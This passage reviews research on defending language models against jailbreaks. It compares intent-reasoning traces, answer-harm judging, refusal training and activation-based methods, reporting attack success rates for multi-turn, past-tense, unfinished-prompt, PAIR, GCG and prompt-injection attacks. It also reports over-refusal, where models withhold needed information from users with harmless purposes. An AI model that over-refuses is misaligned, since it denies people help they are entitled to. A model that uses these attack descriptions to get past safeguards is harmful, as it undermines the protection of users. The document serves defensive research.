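In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call intent "relatively subjective". They show that o3, which OpenAI trained to refuse according to the user's apparent intent, fully answered one technical question but refused a more bluntly worded one that asked for exactly the same information.

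Models can also mistake a harmless intent for a harmful one. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. It listed the pieces of information that would satisfy each purpose, about 18 on average, and counted how many the response contained. The models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when the same request stated its purpose. The models had withheld information they had because they misread the user's intent.

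However, a stated purpose can't establish intent in practice, because a real attacker would falsely give the same reasons that Zheng and colleagues' simulated users all gave honestly.

### Judging what the answer would enable

One reply to this objection is that the model should judge what its answer would make possible, and how bad that would be, instead of guessing the user's intent. Detailed instructions for causing serious harm are dangerous whoever asks for them. If 100,000 people ask a question and one in 1,000 means harm, the same answer reaches 100 people who mean harm.

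*Friend or Foe* compares these approaches directly using two prompts, with mixed results. On Qwen, the answer prompt had a lower ASR than the intent prompt (40% vs. 55%) and caused fewer refusals on XSTest (8% vs. 16%). The intent prompt had a much lower ASR on GPT-4.1 (16% vs. 50%) and DeepSeek-R1 (12% vs. 44%). If each figure comes from 50 requests, the ASR gap on Qwen could easily be chance, but the other two are too large for that. The researchers conclude that analysing the input works better than predicting the harm of the output.

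That conclusion may be too general, because the prompts also differ in what they allow. Under the intent prompt, a model that suspects harm should decline to give detailed instructions. Under the answer prompt, it may still give general information, and the judge may have counted some of those responses as harmful. Prompting also shows only what a model can do without further training.

Yuan and colleagues trained models to judge their answers. During reinforcement learning, each response received the reward

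$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe response earns nothing however helpful it is. A refusal can earn a good reward if it offers useful alternatives. The policy asks whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm. Intent still matters in one case, since the model should refuse anyone who openly states a plan to hurt someone.

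They compared two versions of a model on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts. The versions differed only in safety training, with one trained to refuse and the other trained with this reward. The reward-trained version was safer when the user's purpose was ambiguous and about as safe otherwise. Human reviewers, who judged responses to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. The reviewers found the reward-trained version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

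This is better evidence for judging answers than the result from a single prompt, but it concerns a slightly different question, because the prompts came from ordinary use and most were not written to deceive the model. OpenAI was also testing its own method on its own models.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, give reasons to doubt that the approach is reliable yet. They wrote 115 tasks in three versions each, with a harmless, an ambiguous and a harmful purpose, and added four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. They tested 20 models. On average, a model responded safely to all five ambiguous wordings for 53% of tasks, unsafely to all five for 21%, and safely to some but not others for 25%.

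They also found that general information is not a safe compromise. For ambiguous requests, 58% of high-level answers were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Only 19% were unsafe when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that concretely. An abstract answer can still explain why something works or where its weak points are. These results count against the answer prompt in *Friend or Foe*, which offers general information as a fallback.

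Uppaal and colleagues then showed each model the ambiguous prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Sometimes the model chose an unrestricted answer, so it had missed the risk. Sometimes it chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it had recognised the risk but failed to act on it. Both failures were common, but GPT-5.4 made the second more often. Training a model to write down the risk before answering might help with missed risks, but would not by itself stop the model from ignoring what it wrote.

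All of these figures depend on an automatic grader that had trouble with ambiguous requests. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its scores differed from the mean human score by an average of 0.78 points, while a single human annotator's scores differed from the mean of the other annotators' by an average of 0.56.

### Intent spread over several turns

A conversation can supply evidence that a single prompt lacks. Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks harmful alone. A safeguard that considers only the latest message and the reply before it misses the attack. It relies on the faulty assumption that the current turn contains everything needed to judge safety, which *DeepContext* (2026) describes as a Markov property. All of Intent-FT's training records are single requests, so it was not trained to combine clues from different turns.

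*THRD* (2026) describes a defence that needs no training and combines the two approaches above. It infers the user's cumulative intent from the whole conversation, read in order, and separately checks whether the model's response is safe. It includes the second check because models are better at recognising harmful content when they evaluate a text than when they write one.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason about the conversation before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, argues for both a harmless and a hostile reading of the user's intent, and scores both. It then gives an overall risk score and chooses whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 conversations from five attacks, 2,400 harmless conversations, and 600 harmless ones about sensitive subjects. They used supervised training first, then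 reinforcement learning.

The tests used harmful goals absent from training, with the five training attacks and two others, FITD and AMA. The table compares TRACE with STAIR, a defence that reasons about the safety of individual prompts.

| Defence | ASR, average of the five training attacks (%) | ASR, FITD (%) | ASR, AMA (%) | Safe XSTest questions answered in full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 80.8 | 48.3 | 92.8 |
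| STAIR | 35.2 | 24.2 | 20.0 | 62.0 |
| TRACE, supervised training only | 27.8 | 35.0 | 29.2 | 94.4 |
| TRACE | 12.5 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 93.6 |

TRACE clearly protects against the two unseen attacks, which is some of the best evidence that reasoning about intent can transfer. But its lead over STAIR shrinks from almost 23 points on the training attacks to about 4 on FITD and 1 on AMA, so much of that lead is specific to the attacks it trained on. With 120 goals per attack, differences as small as those on FITD and AMA could be due to chance. STAIR achieves similar protection on the unseen attacks by failing to answer over a third of safe questions in full, so TRACE has a much larger advantage on harmless questions. Miah and colleagues did not compare TRACE with a model trained on the same conversations without traces, so we can't say how much the traces contributed.

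*ShallowDefend* comes closer to that comparison. Its model writes an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision, then a reply. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on conversations from five attack families, mixed equally with harmless conversations. They rewarded one version for making the right decision and the other for giving a reply that a judge found acceptable. They also trained ordinary supervised models on the same conversations, with safe replies and no assessment. The table gives the average share of safe replies over five tests, and the share on MHJ, a set of conversations by human attackers.

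| Model | Defence | Safe replies, average (%) | Safe replies, MHJ (%) | XSTest refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 |
| | Supervised, no assessment | 75.9 | 55.1 | 14.0 |
| | Decision reward | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 |
| | Judge reward | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 |
| | Supervised, no assessment | 59.9 | 35.6 | 17.6 |
| | Decision reward | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 |
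| | Judge reward | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 |

MHJ is only partly a test of unseen attacks, though the researchers treat it as one. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) lists the seven types of tactic in MHJ, and two of them, echoing and hidden-intention streamlining, are also among ShallowDefend's five training families. The gains on MHJ are still substantial for Qwen. On Llama, the decision reward improved little on supervised training, and refusals of harmless questions doubled compared with no defence.

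In a further experiment on Llama, the researchers removed the decision and kept the assessment. Safety fell on every test, and on the human-written attacks it fell below that of the undefended model. When they removed the assessment and kept the decision, safety fell much less, and the main effect was more over-refusal. The assessment-only version is the one most like Intent-FT, whose traces deliberately contain no safe or unsafe label. Stating the intent seems to have helped this model decide when a refusal was unnecessary, while most of the protection came from committing to a decision. Intent-FT's refusals may still connect the intent to a decision without a label, because its answers often refer back to the deduced intent, but nobody has checked this in conversations.

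Neither defence has been tested against a determined attacker who knows how it works. The *ShallowDefend* tests replayed scripted conversations, and Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the format of the trace might manipulate it.

Longer conversations don't remove the ambiguity either. Zheng and colleagues also simulated 5,970 conversations in which the users with harmless purposes replied to the model's first answer. When at least one message clarified the purpose, the models eventually supplied between 37.0% and 75.2% of the information the users needed. For 13 of the 14 models, this was close to or above what they gave when the purpose was clear from the start. Repeating or arguing for the request without clarifying the purpose helped much less. The effect on safety varied by model. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 1.5 to 2.1, while Qwen3-Next-80B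 rose from 1.5 to 3.9, just below the level the researchers count as harmful.

In one of the clarifications that Zheng and colleagues simulated, the user explains that the request is for a course or for research. TRACE trains its model to look for signs of manipulation, including an academic or professional reason. Both choices make sense, because honest and dishonest users give the same explanation. TRACE weighs a harmless reading against the hostile one, and its training included harmless conversations about sensitive subjects. But its over-refusal tests, XSTest and PHTest, consist of single prompts, so they do not measure how it treats a student who explains why they are asking.

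## Comparison with other training methods on held-out attacks

An intent trace uses extra tokens on every request, so it is worth having only if training methods that use fewer tokens carry over less well to unseen attacks. Several groups have trained models on some attacks, or on none, and tested them on others. Some of their methods make the model reason before it answers, while others only teach it to refuse. Their attacks, judges and models differ too much to rank the methods, so the fairest measure of each method is how much it improves on its own undefended model.

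### Refusals that did not carry over

Before Intent-FT, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) that refusal training often fails when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense. They attribute the failure mainly to the training data, whose refusal examples don't cover past-tense requests.

Refusals carry over well to other languages and to some encodings, even though these look much stranger to a person than a change of tense. The researchers suspect that models represent a concept in much the same way in any language, but need distinct representations for different tenses. If so, how strange an attack looks to a person is a poor predictor of how hard it will be for the model to refuse.

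The models may still have been able to recognise the harm. Llama-3 was already fairly robust with a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and direct fine-tuning taught models to refuse past-tense requests. But such fine-tuning only fixes failures that someone has already found. Some past-tense questions are also ambiguous, because an honest user could ask them out of an interest in history.

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied harmful requests that break off mid-sentence. They sorted these prompts into nine kinds by the type of phrase at the break, then fine-tuned a Llama-3 model on three of the kinds to refuse immediately, even where the refusal didn't fit the sentence.

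The model became much more resistant to only one of the three kinds of attack it was trained on. Of the six held-out kinds, it became more resistant to one and more vulnerable to most of the others, although the changes were mostly small. It also improved more on complete requests than on the unfinished ones in its training data.

Kim and colleagues attribute the result to shortcut learning. The model seems to have learned to refuse in response to a distinctive phrase, which doesn't help when an attack uses phrases that are just as common in harmless text. The same tuning made Qwen3-4B produce harmful text more often. The researchers think the new refusal style clashed with that model's tendency to reinterpret harmful requests safely instead of refusing them.

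These held-out prompts were barely new, since they used the same device and changed only the type of phrase at the break. The harm was also explicit. Models gave harmful responses to unfinished prompts more often than to complete ones, and when they refused, they tended to do so after finishing the sentence. They could apparently recognise the harm, but too late. The judge counted an attack as successful if the response contained any harmful content, even a few words before a refusal.

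### From plain harmful requests to disguised ones

AttentionSwitch provides the best evidence that a model doesn't need a trace. Obidov and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and select a fifth of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They then train around 10,000 parameters to turn each selected head's output up or down while the model reads the prompt. The training targets are refusals based on the model's own for harmful requests, and the model's own answers for harmless ones. With so few parameters, the learned part can do little more than strengthen or weaken what the model already computes.

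The main version learned from three attack families, while another learned from only 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. Across five models and nine kinds of harmful prompt, the main version rejected 96.6% of the prompts and the other rejected 96.4%, so including disguised requests in training made almost no difference.

The version trained on plain requests had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.6%, down from 28.8% with no defence. Refusals of safe XSTest questions rose only from 8.6% to 10.3%.

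The average makes transfer look easier than it was, because one of the nine kinds is the plain request itself and six come from automatic token searches, which the undefended models often resisted. PAIR was the most successful attack on the undefended models. The researchers tested the defence on PAIR prompts written against the undefended models, and also ran PAIR afresh against the defended ones. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the version trained on plain requests.

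| Model | All nine kinds, undefended | All nine kinds, defended | PAIR, undefended | PAIR, defended, reused prompts | PAIR, defended, fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5 | 1.3 | 28.5 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 38.3 | 6.5 | 62.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 56.8 | 6.9 | 69.8 | 10.6 | 24.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.2 | 1.2 | 52.8 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 14.2 | 1.9 | 42.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 |

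With reused prompts, PAIR's average attack success rate fell from 51.1% to 6.2%. With fresh prompts it was 18.5%, which is still a large improvement but about three times the rate with reused prompts. On Llama, the fresh attack succeeded on 21.7% of requests, compared with 28.5% with no defence. With 235 requests, that difference could be due to chance.

Intent-FT cut PAIR's ASR on the same Llama model from 88% to 19%, which eliminated a far larger share of the successful attacks. The comparison is rough because PAIR was much stronger in those tests, the judge was different, and Intent-FT had 100 harmful training examples instead of 15. The result still suggests that traces may give extra protection against an attacker who keeps rewording the request.

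The same study shows that a model can seem to resist unseen attacks because it refuses most requests. The researchers fine-tuned all of each model's weights on 30 examples, half harmful and half harmless. The average attack success rate fell to 3.9%, but the models gave helpful responses to only 24.6% of ordinary requests.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, trained models to reason before answering, without requiring them to state the user's goal. A larger reasoning model wrote the training examples, using harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary ones from Alpaca. Each step of the reasoning ends with a marker that labels it safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. As well as imitating this text, the model learns to prefer the right marker $t^+$ to the opposite one $t^-$ by minimising

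$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\log p(t^+ \mid x, y) - \log p(t^- \mid x, y)\right),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the reasoning and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The loss falls as the gap between the two log-probabilities grows.

AdvBench requests are harmful but undisguised, so PAIR and GCG were both unfamiliar. Averaged over six models, ASR fell from 51.7% to 3.0% for PAIR and from 60.7% to 1.2% for GCG. The GCG result is weak evidence that the models recognise harm, because a filter that blocks unusually unpredictable text cut GCG's ASR to 2.5% but left PAIR's almost unchanged.

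The teacher model, which wrote the training examples, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 17% under both attacks, much higher than most of the models trained on them. General reasoning ability is therefore not enough to resist these attacks, and the safety markers or the safety instructions given to the teacher probably mattered too.

Three things weaken the result. Zhu and colleagues used attack prompts written against other models, which can make a defence look stronger than it is, as the AttentionSwitch figures show. The software hides any reasoning or answer marked unsafe, so some of the protection could come from this filter if the tests included it. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with filters and altered inputs, but they didn't run these attacks against a model trained to refuse the same AdvBench requests without reasoning. The comparison therefore can't show that the reasoning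 was necessary.

A detector can work without any jailbreak examples. Zhang and colleagues built one from the paths harmless prompts take through a model's layers, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) over ten attacks on Llama2-7B.

### Held-out categories of attack

In *SecureCAI*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant that helps cybersecurity analysts read logs, emails and malware. They focused mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in that material. They trained the model to follow written principles, such as never running a command found in a file under analysis. The model learns first from answers revised to follow the principles, then from pairs of good and bad answers. A final stage makes known unsafe answers less likely.

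SecureCAI was tested on four attack categories held out of its training data: manipulation over several turns, encoded text, camouflaged meaning and role play. With 5,000 test prompts in each category, its attack success rate (ASR) was between 6.2% and 9.1%, with an average of 7.9%. A model trained with standard Constitutional AI, which also uses written principles but more general ones, averaged 50.5%. The paper doesn't report results for an untrained model on these categories. On the six categories in the training data, the average ASR was 4.3% for SecureCAI, 40.4% for standard Constitutional AI and 80.4% for the untrained model.

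The held-out result is hard to trust. The training set and the main test set have the same size, 51,750, and the same categories, so the 4.3% may come from examples the model had already seen. The method also checks new principles against held-out attacks before adopting them. If those attacks came from the four test categories, the categories weren't fully held out. As printed, one term in the training objective has the wrong sign and would make unsafe answers more likely, but this is presumably a misprint.

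Even a reliable result would be weak evidence about jailbreaks. The model can resist any instruction planted in a file, whatever its wording, by treating the file's contents as material to analyse. A jailbreak comes from the user, whose requests the model is supposed to follow, so the model can't spot the attack by its source and has to consider what the user is asking for.

### A different kind of harm

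In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the type of harm instead of the way a request disguises it. They studied household instructions for robots, some of which are dangerous although the words are harmless, such as microwaving an egg. They call these "physical jailbreaks" and call instructions with openly dangerous wording "textual jailbreaks", and they separated the two by searching for 25 keywords. Neither kind is a jailbreak in the usual sense, since nobody is trying to hide a harmful goal.

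They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on safe instructions and one kind of unsafe instruction, then tested it on the other kind. They also trained a probe on both kinds. The table shows the percentage of unsafe instructions each probe caught.

| Model | Trained on dangerous wording, tested on physical danger | Trained on physical danger, tested on dangerous wording | Trained on both, tested on physical danger |
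|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.8 | 68.1 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.6 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 31.6 | 85.0 | 81.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 38.0 | 67.3 | 86.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 25.7 | 71.7 | 77.0 |

A probe trained on dangerous wording missed most of the physical dangers. A probe trained on physical dangers did much better at detecting dangerous wording, perhaps because a probe that can't rely on keywords has to learn something about consequences. The two kinds of danger also had different representations. In Qwen2.5-3B, the angle between the two probes was 76 degrees, compared with an average of 60 degrees when the researchers split the unsafe instructions at random.

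Part of the gap comes from the probes' detection threshold. On the Qwen models, the probes trained on dangerous wording raised no false alarms, which suggests a very strict threshold. A simpler classifier trained on the same examples caught 44% to 62% of the physical dangers on these models, while wrongly flagging 16% to 22% of safe instructions. The 20% to 38% in the table therefore probably understates what the probes could detect. Even so, training on both kinds of examples worked much better, with false alarms on only 12% to 14% of safe instructions on the Qwen models.

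### Is it enough that the model already recognises the harm?

These studies suggest that a defence may transfer well when the model already recognises the harm, and badly when the kind of harm or input changes.

AttentionSwitch fits the conjecture. It mostly strengthens existing behaviour, and training on 15 plain harmful requests was enough to make models reject most disguised ones. This training cut OpenChat's compliance with plain harmful requests from 31.5% to 2.1%. Fifteen examples could hardly have taught it what is harmful, so it probably already recognised more harm than it refused. The results on physical dangers also fit, since that harm was of a different kind and the detector missed most of it.

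Unfinished prompts are an exception, because models seemed to recognise the harm in them, but training on three kinds didn't protect the model against most of the others. Recognising harm therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for refusal. The model must also be able to refuse at the point where it chooses whether to comply, and ordinary refusal training mainly teaches it to refuse at the start of a response. An unfinished sentence puts the model partway through a text, where a refusal would sound odd.

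A trace could help here because it gives the model a new place to start. The opening tag that helps Intent-FT against pre-filled answers might also help with unfinished prompts, but nobody seems to have tested this.

An intent trace would help less with the physical dangers. A user who asks a robot to microwave an egg wants a cooked egg, and a trace that says so would be correct. To recognize the danger, the model would need to reason about what the action does. Asking a model only for a verdict is not enough. On a balanced test of 2,000 instructions, Qwen2.5 models asked to answer "safe" or "unsafe" labeled between 71% and 89% of the safe ones unsafe.

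The past-tense results could support either side, because the models may have failed to recognize the harm, or they may have recognized it and answered because nothing in their training tied it to a refusal. None of these studies measured recognition on the held-out attacks before training, so they can't test the conjecture properly.

### What a trace costs

A trace of $t$ tokens before an answer of $a$ tokens increases the output by a fraction $t/a$. The trace in the invented café example has 67 words, or roughly 90 tokens. It adds 10% to the output for a 900-token essay and makes the output four times as long for a 30-token reply. If the software hides the trace and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the user waits nearly two extra seconds for the first word.

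Most of this overhead falls on honest users, because nearly all requests are harmless. Their traces can be shorter than the café trace, since they only have to restate a plain request. More general safety reasoning takes more words. A sample from *Reasoning-to-Defend* uses about 130 words to refuse one request.

The fastest alternatives add almost no delay when the model is in use. Refusal training adds no tokens, and AttentionSwitch raised the average generation time from 196.9 to 202.1 milliseconds per response, an increase of less than 3%. SecureCAI, which surrounds the model with several layers of checks, was about 23% slower than the baseline models.

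Traces also make attacks harder. Yeo and colleagues report that attackers needed more iterations against Intent-FT than against any other defence they tested, and still succeeded least often.

The price of each harmful answer that the traces prevent is

$$\frac{t}{q\,T},$$

where $q$ is the share of requests that are attacks and $T$ is the transfer effect, the drop in ASR compared with a control without traces. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack and $T$ is 20 percentage points. With 90-token traces, each prevented answer costs

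$$\frac{90}{0.001 \times 0.2} = 450{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

If $T$ is only 2 points, the price is 4.5 million tokens.

Yeo and colleagues suggest a classifier that would switch the trace on only for suspicious requests, which could reduce token use. If it caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests, the average would fall from 90 tokens per request to about 4.6, or about 25,000 tokens per prevented answer. This assumes that traces work as well on the attacks it catches as on attacks in general. The other 10% would reach the model without a trace, and the classifier might miss far more attacks of an unfamiliar kind, as the probes did with physical danger.

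### When to use intent traces

The table summarises the tests on held-out attacks. The ASRs are not comparable between rows.

| Method | Writes a trace? | Training signal | Held-out test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-FT on Llama | Yes | Stated goal, then a refusal | PAIR, fresh prompts | ASR from 88% to 19% |
| Reasoning-to-Defend | Yes | Reasoning with safety markers | PAIR, prompts written for other models | Average ASR from 51.7% to 3.0% |
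| AttentionSwitch, plain requests only | No | Refusals | PAIR, fresh prompts | Average ASR from 51.1% to 18.5% |
| Refusal tuning on unfinished prompts | No | Immediate refusals | Six other kinds of unfinished prompt | Most became more vulnerable |
| SecureCAI | No | Written principles and preferred answers | Four categories of attack | ASR 7.9%, compared with 50.5% for standard Constitutional AI |
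| Probe trained on dangerous wording | No | Safe and unsafe labels | Physically dangerous instructions | Missed 62% to 80% |

AttentionSwitch achieved a good deal of transfer without traces, so traces are not necessary for it. The case for traces is strongest when attackers can keep rewording a request or can control how the response begins, provided that the developer controls the software that adds the opening tag. It is also strong for a model that already reasons at length before answering, because one more sentence about the user's goal adds very little computation.

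For a service with short answers and few attacks, it makes sense to start with a method that uses less compute. Developers could train the model on plain harmful requests and plenty of harmless ones, then test it on new attacks. If too many of those attacks still succeed, they could turn traces on for suspicious requests before using them on every request.

For a new kind of harm, such as physical danger, it is better to add training examples of that harm and train the model to reason about consequences, because stating the user's goal won't reveal a danger the user hasn't thought of.

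Developers of any service should estimate $T$ on several held-out families before deciding. The control requires one extra fine-tuning run on a few hundred examples.
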